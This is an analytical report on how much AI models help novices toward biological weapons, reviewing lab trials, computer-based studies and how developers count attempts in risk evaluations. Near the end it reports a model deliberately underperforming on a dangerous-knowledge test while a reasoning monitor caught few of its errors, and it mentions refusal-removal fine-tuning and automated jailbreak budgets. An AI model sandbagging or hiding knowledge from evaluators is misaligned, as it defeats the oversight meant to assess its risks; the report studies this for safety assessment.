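How far the argument carries over to biology is much less clear. Breivik made a conventional bomb, which is the easiest category in the rule of thumb by Danzig and colleagues. The comparison also measures complexity, which may not be the main difficulty. In the earlier five-step example, seeing which step had failed more than tripled the chance of success, although the steps were no easier. A long procedure with visible results can be easier to learn alone than a short one without them. To extend the argument, Brent and McKelvey would need to show that failures in biology are as easy to interpret as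 those Breivik met.

Breivik is also a single success. Nobody knows how many people with similar plans gave up or hurt themselves, so his case shows that such a plan can succeed but not how often. Bleek's review opens with Breivik, whose manifesto also advocated biological weapons, though no evidence has emerged that he ever obtained one. He may never have seriously tried, so this shouldn't be counted as a failed attempt alongside his successful bomb.

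Ben Ouagrham-Gormley holds nearly the opposite view. She says some skills are hard to put into words, and the people who have them often don't know that they do. In her favourite example, from ordinary research, a Belgian postdoctoral researcher spent about a year at a laboratory in New York learning one technique that any textbook describes. By the end he could do it there, but he couldn't repeat it in Belgium, and he and his colleagues could only guess why. She also says scientists sometimes fail repeatedly, then succeed while doing what they believe is the same thing, and never learn what changed.

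Her interview appears to predate the RAND paper, so it isn't a direct reply, but she was already sceptical about AI. She said that new tools solve some problems and create others, and that users need expertise to notice when something has gone wrong and to tell whether they or the tool caused it. She pointed to Libya, which bought uranium enrichment equipment on the black market. It stayed in its crates, where inspectors later found it, because nobody there knew how to use it. She did not rule out AI contributing to a biological weapon. But she complained that whenever a technology appears, people jump from no help to complete help, when they should ask whether it helps by half a percent or by ten.

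Part of this disagreement is about the definition. If knowledge stops being tacit as soon as someone writes it down, then anything a model can explain was never part of the barrier, so the barrier can't be shown to have fallen. The underlying question is how much of the skill a novice lacks can be put into words, and whether the novice can then act on them at the bench. Neither side has measured this. Brent and McKelvey rely on conversations with models and on their own framework, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley relies on memories of programmes that ended decades ago. The crates in Libya held machines that could not answer questions, and the Belgian researcher failed despite having excellent teachers. A model differs from both the machines and the teachers, so finding out what it adds takes an experiment with people.

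### What the record leaves out

Of two known non-state efforts to make and spread airborne biological weapons, one killed people. That is a success rate of 50%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 99%. Including less advanced efforts lowers the rate but requires deciding what counts as an attempt. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) describes al-Qaeda's biological work in Afghanistan as mildly serious, poorly carried out and without results. It isn't clear whether that work should count as a failed attempt or only as a plan.

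Deadly attacks are also better documented than failures, because police, courts and researchers investigate them, while a group that fails quietly may leave no record. The same imbalance exists within the record on Aum. Bleek notes that the Japanese authorities took more interest in the chemical programme because it had caused casualties, and nobody seems to have questioned the key members in any detail about the biological programme until Danzig's team began its interviews in 2008. That was some fifteen years after the events, and some of the interviewees were on death row. The evidence about why failures happened is therefore weakest for biology, where risk assessors need it most.

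Selection can also bias these histories towards failure. A state or group that succeeded in secret and never used its weapon would not appear in them as a success, and the programmes that do appear may be the badly run ones that came to light.

Every programme described here predates current AI, so the failures show how hard the work was for people with books, colleagues and, in the later cases, the internet. Most of the actors were organisations with millions of dollars or more. No history covers the actor developers worry about most, a novice or small group with little money and a capable AI model.

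## Trials with novices at the bench

The best evidence about novices using AI models comes from the trial by Hong and colleagues, which the research non-profit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Its 153 participants could try each laboratory task as often as they liked, and the researchers recorded how many attempts the successful participants needed.

### The Active Site trial

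Nobody in the trial had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half came from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

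Three of the five tasks formed a core series that represented making a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping cells alive over several generations (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus that cannot replicate by itself. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. The staff who measured the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

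| Task | Succeeded, internet only | Succeeded, with AI | Median attempts to succeed, internet only | Median attempts to succeed, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | 8 | 5 |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% | 4 | 3 |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% | 2 | 2 |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% | 2 | 2 |
| Measuring an amount of RNA | 7% | 10% | 2 | 2 |
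| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | – | – |

The main measure was completing all three core tasks, which five people did without AI and four did with it. Active Site points out that with so few completions, one or two lucky participants can swing the result. The 95% confidence interval is therefore so wide that AI access could have cut the completion rate to a quarter or multiplied it by 2.6.

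The researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI help makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability of any benefit. They chose this analysis after the fact, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance. But other results also suggest a benefit. The share of people who reached each intermediate step was higher in the AI group for 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group succeeded at cell culture, compared with 63% of the others. A modest benefit seems more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely.

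This was much less than most people had expected. In a companion survey, subject-matter experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. The trial's planners had assumed 40% and 19%. All of them overestimated how well novices would do even without AI. Similarly, the former weapons scientists first called the work easy and then thought of more and more obstacles.

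In reflections published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's organisers reports that several people lowered their risk estimates somewhat after seeing the result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that respondents' estimates of biological risk converged notably once they had seen the results and one another's forecasts. The respondents also thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high, so they evidently saw bench skill as only one of several obstacles to a novice causing an outbreak.

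### How many attempts people needed

The table's medians of two to four attempts at a core task describe only the people who succeeded, who were a small minority in cloning and virus production. The medians therefore don't show that a novice needs only two to four attempts. At least two very different situations would produce the same numbers.

Two different sets of assumptions match the observed results for cloning and virus production fairly well. In the first, everyone has a 5% chance of success on each try, and eight weeks leave time for three tries. About 14% of people then succeed, and the median successful person needs two tries. In the second, 15% of people have a 40% chance on each try, the rest have no chance, and everyone has time for ten tries. About 15% of people then succeed, and the median is again two tries.

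Doubling the attempt budget would raise the success rate from 14% to 26% in the first situation and leave it at 15% in the second. Telling the two apart requires knowing how many attempts the unsuccessful participants made, which the published table doesn't include.

Some indirect evidence suggests that participants' chances of success differed a lot. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before starting virus production, so completing the core sequence meant succeeding at both cloning and virus production. Of the 128 people who attended nearly every session, nine succeeded at both, compared with about four expected if success at one were unrelated to success at the other. Scores on a reasoning test also predicted success at cell culture, while prior biology experience (of which nobody had much) did not. The results therefore probably reflect a good deal of the second situation, in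 which extra attempts help most people little and a few people a lot.

The attempt counts may also be too low. The researchers scored the samples that participants handed in, so work that failed before producing a sample may not have counted as an attempt.

Comparing the two groups avoids some of these problems. In cell culture, the median successful participant needed three attempts with AI and four without. Half of the AI group had succeeded by day 31, and half of the internet group by day 45. This 14-day gap exaggerates the typical saving, because the internet group only just passed 50% before the trial ended. Averaged over the whole period, the saving was about six days. Participants also worked on several tasks at once, so the day counts include time spent on other tasks.

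Needing three attempts instead of four would matter to someone who can make only three. A score that records only whether people had succeeded by the end of the eight weeks would not show this benefit, which is a practical reason for trials to also publish the number of attempts and the time taken.

### Advice that looked right

In the cloning task, the AI group asked for its first materials sooner than the internet group did, but it was no quicker to ask for the right ones. Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong answers about this task, and the participants evidently acted on many of them.

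If the novices had been able to recognise the wrong advice, they should have kept their head start through to the first correct request. Perhaps some of them did suspect an error but couldn't get a better answer from the model. Either way, fast advice helped little without someone to check it. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told the Hindustan Times, in *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

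Between the second week and the eighth, people in the AI group came to think that the models helped them less, while people in the internet group grew more convinced that a model would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. The AI group's growing scepticism did not necessarily help them tell which advice was wrong, even if they knew that a fair share of it was.

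*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by SecureBio and RAND, reviews the participants' conversations with the models. It finds that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only thing holding the novices back.

These results bear on the dispute between Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and the RAND authors Brent and McKelvey. More than half of the internet group managed cell culture without a mentor, although it was supposed to be the task that depended most on skills learned from one. AI also seems to have helped most with that task. It didn't help with cloning, which depended more on having the right information. If tacit knowledge had been the main barrier throughout, one would expect roughly the opposite pattern.

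The distinction matters for predictions because better models can remove the barrier of wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues show that models from 2026 give more accurate advice than those from mid-2025. It is unknown how much that accuracy would improve success at the bench. The cloning task also required people to perform several steps correctly after choosing their materials. In the virus production task, both groups had a low success rate for reasons that can't be explained by the material requests.

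Users catch errors more easily when they can see that the advice doesn't fit what is in front of them. During preparations for the Los Alamos study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a model that could watch and talk kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had no red button. This confused the volunteers, but they knew immediately that the advice was wrong. A wrong choice of materials is harder to catch because it looks the same as a right one until the result comes in.

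### Better feedback than an attacker would have

The trial removed much of the cost and some of the ambiguity of laboratory work, and almost all of the danger. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and free materials, and the right materials were always somewhere on the list. They were paid by the hour. Failing cost them nothing except time, and since everything they handled was low-risk and legal, their stopping risk was close to zero. (Twenty-five people did leave early or miss too many sessions, but not because of an arrest or a poisoning.)

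Participants also got unusually good feedback on their work. Each task had a fixed standard of success, and trained staff measured what participants handed in. In the cloning task, an outside company sequenced the DNA that participants had made and returned the results within a day. Someone working in secret would have to do without much of this feedback or get it without attracting attention.

After the trial ended, but before they knew which results belonged to which group, the researchers lowered the pass mark for virus production to a level their own staff could reach with the small amounts of material provided. Someone working alone cannot tell from a failed experiment whether the goal was realistic.

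Hong and colleagues also separated the tasks. They supplied the ingredients for virus production, so participants could attempt it even if they had failed at cloning. In terms of the five-step example, this is much closer to retrying single steps than to repeating the whole chain. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

METR reports that the trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took the dedicated work of four people for more than a year. Most of the money went on fixed costs, so each participant's eight weeks of attempts cost less than $12,400.

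A completion rate of 5–7% is therefore not an estimate of an attacker's chance of success, and the laboratory conditions alone would make it too high.

### Why the trial could understate the risk

The conditions of AI use, by contrast, suggest that the trial understated how much AI could help. The models dated from mid-2025, and two stronger ones arrived only in the last weeks of the trial. Participants had four hours of training in how to use AI, and the rules forbade them to study the tasks outside the sessions. METR stresses that a trial like this measures a combination of what the model can do and how well people use it, and that people may take months to learn to use a new model well or to build better tools around it.

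Usage varied widely. Some people hardly used the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong. Hong and colleagues found that heavier users were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, which they take as evidence against a simple relationship between use and success. That conclusion seems a bit strong, because they estimate that heavier use raised the odds of success by a factor of 1.4, with an interval from 0.7 to 2.7, which is compatible with no effect and also with quite a large one.

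The trial also gave each person only the equivalent of about four weeks of full-time work, while a determined person could spend a year. The researchers released some tasks only partway through, which left even less time for those. With more time, the AI group's lead at the intermediate steps might have led to more completed tasks, or it might have disappeared at the hard steps that stopped almost everyone.

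Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Because so few people completed the core tasks, this trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By a standard calculation, a 90% chance of detecting a doubling would have required more than 400 people in each group. The trial found no significant difference, but this does not show that there was no difference.

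Repeating the trial with newer models and more people could fix these problems. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models. The closest substitute appears to be the reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues, which tested the accuracy of advice and involved no new laboratory work. METR proposes a new trial about every six months, and Active Site says it is committed to repeating its own. Four new frontier models came out during the first trial, so such results will always describe models that are no longer the best.

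### Similar models, with the work on a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, alternating between AI access and the internet alone. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds, did programming and design tasks, each under only one of these conditions. The models came from the same companies and largely the same generation as those in the laboratory trial.

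Here AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, and other publications repeat this, but the figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). Accuracy with AI was about three and a half times accuracy without it. For comparison, the odds ratio for cell culture, the laboratory task where AI seemed to help most, was 1.8.

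The gap between the two studies presumably comes from what each counted as success, since the models were too similar for better AI to explain it. A computer task ends with an answer, but each laboratory task needed the right answer and then days or weeks of correct work. The participants and scoring rules also differed, so the numbers can't be used to calculate how much uplift is lost between computer tasks and laboratory work.

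The computer study also recorded how confident participants were, while the laboratory trial did not report confidence in individual pieces of advice. Confidence was only loosely related to correctness. When participants said they were 100% confident, those with AI were right about 45% of the time and those without it about 35%. AI made people both more accurate and more confident. At any given confidence level above 40%, AI users were right more often, so their confidence was a somewhat better guide to correctness than the other group's, though still a poor one.

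If the same held for laboratory protocols, a person who made a bench attempt only when completely certain would waste more than half of their attempts. That is still far better than picking at random from samples that are right 5% of the time, so novices do have some ability to tell right protocols from wrong ones, though a weak one.

Among the participants with AI, 83% made some effort to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. Models alone still often scored higher than novices who used them. On one test of molecular biology, the models alone scored 49% and the assisted novices 25%. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biological research, the scores were 61% and 42%. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

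So the novices seem to have discarded correct answers as well as accepting wrong ones. Some of the gap may have other causes, such as people not always using the best model available to them. The main exception was a very difficult general exam, where assisted novices scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. That result is hard to rely on because a few participants found the full exam questions online.

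Together, the two studies suggest that the scores developers get by testing a model alone can overstate how well a novice using the model will answer written questions. The overstatement can be much larger for what the novice will achieve in the laboratory.

### Two attempts each at Los Alamos

The Los Alamos study is tiny, but its design is unusually well suited to the question of how to count attempts. Ten laboratory employees with no bench experience tried a routine three-day exercise with a harmless bacterium. Five had only the internet, and the other five also had o1, an OpenAI model. Each participant could make two attempts.

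On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed every step, compared with one of the five without it. After two attempts, the totals were four and three. (The text and the table of results disagree about how many people in the internet group succeeded on the second attempt. These totals follow the table, and the text gives the same ones.)

An evaluator who counted first attempts would report that AI tripled the success rate, while one who counted the best of two would report an increase of a third. This is a real example of the saturation described earlier, though with ten people it could also be luck. If AI had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one on the first attempt would still turn up about one time in four. The second attempts were also not pure retries, because a specialist briefly guided people who were stuck.

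Seven people finished every step and passed the day's check at each stage. When the researchers tested the samples with a laboratory instrument, those from two of the seven, one in each group, did not contain the intended product. Without the instrument, both people would have had good reason to think they had succeeded. If only confirmed products count, three people succeeded with AI and two without.

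Earlier sections dealt mostly with failures whose cause was unclear, but these two participants had no sign that they had failed. An actor in that position stops trying, however many attempts remain, or builds the next stage on something that doesn't work.

The researchers suggest a rule of thumb that bases the size of future trials on an actor's persistence. If a dedicated actor has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, the group with AI should include at least a hundred people, so that the trial can detect a success that happens about 1% of the time. Tying trial size to persistence is a good idea, but a hundred people who each try once are not equivalent to one person who tries a hundred times, as explained with the probability models.

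### Whether people with training gain more

A common objection to all of these studies is that novices are the wrong people to test. Critics argue that novices make poor use of a model's output because they can't judge it, whereas people with training would ask better questions and discard the bad answers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices for this reason, and Hong and colleagues explain in much the same way why their result fell so far short of the benchmarks.

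The checker formula, with invented acceptance rates, shows how large the effect could be. Suppose again that 5% of a model's samples are correct, and that the novice and the trained person both accept 80% of the correct ones. If the novice also accepts half of the incorrect samples, a sample the novice accepts has an 8% chance of being correct. If the trained person accepts only one incorrect sample in twenty, the chance is 46%, so a procedure the trained person accepts from the same model is nearly six times as likely to be correct.

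But on a standard procedure, the trained person's uplift could be small, because someone who can reject 95% of bad protocols may well know a good one already, or know where to look it up. The gain should be greatest for people who know enough to judge an answer but not enough to produce it. These could include a biology graduate working outside their speciality or an expert attempting something new. There are far fewer experts than novices, so a larger effect per person need not mean a larger total risk.

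Few studies have measured this. In the Active Site trial, prior biology experience made no clear difference to how much AI helped with cell culture, though the estimate leaned slightly towards larger gains for people with less experience. We can infer little about experts from this, because the trial excluded anyone with more than a couple of weeks of laboratory experience. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI outscored experts without it on three of four tests, but they did not test experts with AI.

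Some evidence suggests that even trained scientists get less from AI at the bench than at the desk. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory. This fits the novice results, but the finding concerns ordinary research and doesn't come from a controlled comparison of people attempting the same task with and without a model.

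No laboratory trial on the scale of Active Site's seems to have tested people with training. METR considers such trials feasible and essential, but much harder to run than trials with novices. Expert teams are difficult to recruit, success is hard to define when the work is new, and research that could be misused needs stricter oversight. For now, an assessor whose threat model includes a trained actor has no measurement of how often such a person succeeds at the bench or how much AI changes that rate.

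## How published assessments count attempts

Laboratory trials are too slow and expensive to run for every new model. According to SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, while a laboratory study with enough participants costs millions. Researchers might manage one such study a year. Developers' published assessments therefore rely mostly on computer tests, where an extra attempt costs little and evaluators can count attempts almost any way they like. For biology and chemistry, developers often don't state how they counted attempts and rarely explain their choice.

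### Three reports from 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked the reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published with o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, which Reed and Righetti also helped to write. Under this standard, developers should report representative statistics such as a mean or a maximum, the number of runs, and a detailed account of *elicitation*, meaning everything the evaluators did to get the best performance out of the model. Elicitation includes the sampling strategy and the amount of computing spent on each answer.

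None of the three companies described its elicitation in full. Without those details, a reader may not be able to tell whether a score comes from one answer, a vote among several or the best of many. Of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues summarised, at least one company fully met eight and nobody met seven, even partially. (All three reports came out before the standard did, and they are more than a year old. Reed and colleagues have the impression that reporting is becoming more detailed.)

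One of their examples shows that a scoring rule can hide a difference between models. OpenAI tested o3 on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks a single correct answer, and it scored 59%, the same as the earlier o1. SecureBio later gave both models the harder version, in which a response must include every correct statement and no wrong ones. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

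Best-of-many scoring can make a multiple-choice test even easier. If each question has four options, a model that guesses at random has a 94% chance of picking the right answer at least once in ten tries.

### GPT-6 Astra's biology scores

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers one of the most capable models now available. OpenAI uses four tests to judge whether a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. This table shows Astra's results on three of them.

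| Test | Questions | Score | Score if refusals count as correct | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Protocol troubleshooting | 108 | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |

The first two thresholds are estimates of what an expert at the 80th percentile would score, and the third is the score for the experts' most common answers. Astra also exceeded the threshold on the fourth test, so as a precaution OpenAI treats it as having reached the "High" capability level.

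OpenAI doesn't say in its account of these three tests how many times it asked Astra each question or how it combined the answers. The virology score is presumably an average over several runs, which would make it a single-attempt rate. Each response is either right or wrong, so a single run would give a whole number of correct answers, but 55.78% of 322 questions is 179.6.

OpenAI calls the scores that count refusals as correct a "conservative upper bound", and elsewhere in the card it warns that its evaluations are a lower bound on what the model can do. These statements are compatible because they concern different sources of error. Counting refusals as correct accounts for knowledge that the model has but was trained to withhold, though not for gains from better prompts, better tools or further training. On the tacit knowledge test, Astra passes the threshold only if its refusals count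 as correct answers.

Neither bound indicates how many bench attempts a novice would need, or whether a novice could recognise a right answer. OpenAI also considered earlier laboratory studies and writes that further studies may change its conclusion about the High level.

The same card does include an attempt budget for a different test, in which automated attackers try to get past Astra's safeguards. For a budget of n attempts, the model counts as safe only if it withstands all n, and OpenAI plots the result against n. This is a best-of-many rate from the attacker's side. It suits this test because typing a request takes almost no time or money, and the attacker can see at once whether the model has complied. It is much harder for the attacker to tell whether the instructions the model then gives are correct.

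### Voting in biology and retrying in cybersecurity

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) counted attempts differently in two fields and gave a reason for part of the difference. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss model, these researchers at the company trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible. They assumed an adversary with technical expertise and a computing budget of perhaps a few million dollars.

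Taking the most common answer from several copies of the model did not raise the score on multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge in biology. Most of the improvement in biology came from training the model not to refuse and giving it a web browser.

For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues used pass@12. They also plotted pass@k for professional-level hacking exercises and estimated that the model would need 367 tries to solve 75% of them. They thought a well-resourced actor might be able to make that many tries in private, for example when searching published code for weaknesses, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. This is an argument about stopping risk, although they don't use the term.

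They give no such curve for biology and don't explain why. The likely reason is that a model in a hacking exercise has to retrieve a hidden string of text, so success is unmistakable, whereas a wrong answer about a laboratory procedure looks much like a right one. Making 367 bench attempts at two weeks each would also take 14 years. But the threat model limits only the adversary's computing budget, not what the adversary could do in a laboratory.

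Other cybersecurity assessments also mix the two kinds of rate. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59% on one set of challenges, while on another set it reports that the model solved 20 of 22 challenges (91%) at least once. The gap could come partly from the different ways of counting and partly from differences in the difficulty of the challenges.

An assessment is more informative if it gives both the first-attempt success rate and the success rate within several attempts for the same tasks. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the model, reports both for a test of analysing software without access to its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. If the tasks had been equally hard and the attempts independent, Sol would have solved 96% within four, so it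 evidently failed the same tasks repeatedly.

### Three runs of every benchmark

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, the AI company's first open-weight model. The company ran Beam and twelve other open-weight models three times on every automated biology benchmark, and it usually reports the average over all attempts, which is a single-attempt rate. For two tasks in which the model works as an agent with tools, it also reports a best-of-three result, and these results show that the choice of measure can make a large difference.

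In one task, models designed pieces of DNA for ten target sequences, and a program checked the designs. Beam succeeded in 23 of 28 completed attempts, or 82.1%, which put it eleventh of the thirteen models. But it solved every target at least once, so its pass@3 was 100%. Ten other models also scored 100%, so a measure that allowed three attempts was of little use for comparing the models.

(Beam also made two attempts that hit the time limit, and Reflection left them out of the score. Counting them as failures would lower the single-attempt rate to 76.7%. For a person at the bench, an attempt that runs out of time is still an attempt spent.)

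The other task was closer to misuse, and a jury of three AI models marked the answers. Beam averaged 27.9% and again ranked eleventh of thirteen. When Reflection counted only the best of the three answers for each target, Beam's score rose to 51.6% and it moved to fifth. But a user would not have the jury's marks to identify the best answer. Nobody tested the designs from either task in a laboratory.

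Reflection's chemistry benchmark has no attempts to count. It consists of 408 multiple-choice questions. The evaluators take the option to which the model assigns the highest probability instead of having it write an answer, so repeating the test would give the same result. Beam scored 62.4%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Reflection describes no human trial or laboratory work for chemistry.

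In cybersecurity, it reports how many of 50 challenges each model solved, without stating how many runs were behind each count. A single run could include up to 1,000 commands, and the model receives the result of each command before issuing the next. One attempt at a hacking test can therefore include hundreds of small failures and corrections. A person working in a laboratory gets far fewer chances to correct a mistake within one attempt, so single-attempt success rates from the two fields are not really comparable.

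### Twenty novices and a plan on paper

Reflection also ran a small study with 20 people who had not studied science or technology and had at most an undergraduate education. Each spent five hours writing a plan for recreating a dangerous virus in a laboratory. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a competing open-weight model. They had no other help and did no laboratory work. An expert then marked each final plan as pass or fail on 14 weighted indicators.

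The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection acknowledges that the difference is not statistically significant but concludes that neither model gives novices material help.

This conclusion is stronger than the study can support. Every participant had an AI model, so the study compares two models and can't measure uplift. The sample is also too small to rule out a worrying success rate. If a model enabled one novice in ten to write a workable plan, a group of ten would include no one who succeeded 35% of the time. SecureBio considers even laboratory trials of about that size hardly better than anecdotes.

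The study has an advantage over a benchmark because its scores reflect the novices' choices among the model's answers, including any correct advice they discarded. Participants could ask the model as many questions as they liked, but each handed in a single plan, so the scores are closer to selection accuracy than to pass@k. With many more participants and a clear standard for a workable plan, a study of this kind could estimate how often a novice with five hours and one particular model produces such a plan.

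The study could not estimate how often the plan would succeed at the bench, how many bench attempts the novice would need, or what the novice would learn from a failure. Reflection itself notes that the study doesn't capture laboratory skill, troubleshooting or access to materials.

Even for a written plan, a score does not measure the chance of success. In Reflection's marking scheme, 80% of the points come from the separate indicators and only 20% from how far the plan gets through the stages in order. A plan could therefore earn most of the points and still contain a mistake that would ruin it. Reflection also deliberately left several important indicators out of the scheme so that it would not be a source of dangerous information, which means that even a full score would not have guaranteed a complete plan.

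Anthropic's planning trials have the same gap between score and success. In a 2026 trial, biologists with doctorates averaged 0.64 out of 1 with its Claude Mythos Preview model and 0.37 with only the internet. The model clearly improved the plans, but the judges did not consider even the best ones fully viable, so apparently none in either group would have worked from start to finish. Both results are useful, and a report that gives only the average score leaves out the second.

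One Kimi user's score of 56 is hard to interpret. The median score of zero in both groups describes the typical novice well, but the best result may matter more to a government worried about thousands of potential attackers. Ten participants are far too few to show how often someone would score that high.

### One example for three ways of reporting

Evaluators disagree about which success rate to report. To compare the options, suppose a developer tests two models on harmless laboratory procedures. Model A writes a correct protocol one time in ten, whatever the procedure. Model B always writes a correct protocol for a fifth of the procedures and never for the rest. Assume a correct protocol always works when someone carries it out.

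Model A's single-attempt rate is 10% and Model B's is 20%, so B looks twice as dangerous. With a hundred samples, A's best-of-many rate is almost 100% while B's is still 20%, which makes A look five times as dangerous.

### The case for the single-attempt rate

The argument for the single-attempt rate is that it describes how often a person who can't tell good protocols from bad ones will end up with a good one. For the user of Model A, this is 10% of the time, no matter how many samples the model writes.

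The evidence on novices supports this argument. Novices often acted on wrong advice, and voting, the simplest way to choose an answer without a checker, didn't help in the biology test by Wallace and colleagues. The single-attempt rate can also distinguish between models that get the same best-of-many score, such as the eleven that solved all ten targets in Reflection's DNA task. It doesn't depend on how many samples the evaluator takes, so results from different developers are easier to compare.

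But the argument holds only if the user has no checker and only one bench attempt. Suppose the user of Model A has the imperfect checker described earlier, which accepts 80% of correct samples and 20% of incorrect ones. The user's chance of success with one bench attempt is then 31%. The same checker doesn't help the user of Model B, because that model's samples for a given procedure are either all correct or all wrong. So even a mediocre checker makes Model A more dangerous than Model B, and the single-attempt rates rank the two models in the wrong order.

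Three bench attempts have a similar effect without any checker. The user of Model A then has a 27% chance of at least one success, while the user of Model B still has 20%. Single-attempt rates also leave out the risk from many separate actors, each of whom might succeed once by chance.

Testing a model on its own can also understate the performance of a product that chooses among several drafts. When OpenAI assessed GPT-5, it also ran its biology tests on a "pro" version, because using more computing in parallel can raise scores on some tests.

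### The case for the best-of-many rate

People who favour the best-of-many rate think evaluators should report a number that errs on the high side. SecureBio argues that wrongly ruling out a biological risk is far worse than raising a false alarm. It also considers benchmark scores to be lower bounds in most cases, because a motivated user with time and resources can probably get more out of a model than a standard test run does.

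Checking may also improve after the evaluation. This matters most for open-weight models such as gpt-oss and Beam, because a developer can't take the weights back. Someone could draw a hundred samples from Model A today and use a much better checker on them next year. The single-attempt rate would still be 10%, but the person's chance of success could be several times higher than when the developer decided to publish the model.

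A low best-of-many rate is much more informative than a high one. If a hundred samples from Model B contain no correct protocol for a procedure, even a perfect checker will not find one. SecureBio similarly argues that a poor benchmark score from a properly elicited model is evidence against the corresponding risk. A high best-of-many rate could mean that the model is seriously dangerous, or only that it produces some correct samples that nobody can pick out from the rest.

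This position is weak because drawing more samples corrects for only one kind of under-elicitation, bad luck in a single draw. The biology gains that Wallace and colleagues achieved came mostly from removing refusals and adding a browser, and more samples from the original model could not have replaced the browser. A model might also hide what it knows. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide the fact, Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, and a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. A model that concealed its knowledge consistently could do so in all hundred samples. Evaluators who worry about these problems should improve the elicitation directly and report the results.

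A best-of-many rate is also not a strict upper bound on what a person can achieve, because a trained user might correct a faulty protocol and succeed even if no sample was right as written.

The argument about future checkers also has a limit. A program that can reliably recognise a good protocol next year may well be able to write one. If so, the old model's samples add little to the danger, and the new program needs assessing instead.

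### The case for a stated attempt budget

Under the third approach, evaluators decide in advance who the user is, how many bench attempts they can make and what checker they have, then report the chance of success within those limits. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend fixed budgets. They also found that organisations use different budgets, threat models and judges, which makes their results hard to compare. OpenAI already plots its results against a budget when it tests Astra's safeguards, and Wallace and colleagues at least discussed which actors could make 367 attempts.

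This table gives an example of such a report for the two invented models. In the rows with an imperfect checker, the user draws many samples from the model and tests in the laboratory only those the checker accepts.

| Assumed user | Bench attempts | Checker | Success with Model A | Success with Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice with one chance | 1 | None | 10% | 20% |
| Novice with some money | 3 | None | 27% | 20% |
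| Trained person with one chance | 1 | Imperfect | 31% | 20% |
| Trained person with some money | 3 | Imperfect | 67% | 20% |
| Persistent novice | 10 | None | 65% | 20% |

Neither of the simpler rates contains this information. Model B is worse for the novice with one chance, and Model A is worse for everyone else. Model A's success rate ranges from 27% to 67% depending on the user. A developer worried mainly about the first kind of user would rightly make different decisions about the two models than one worried about the fourth.

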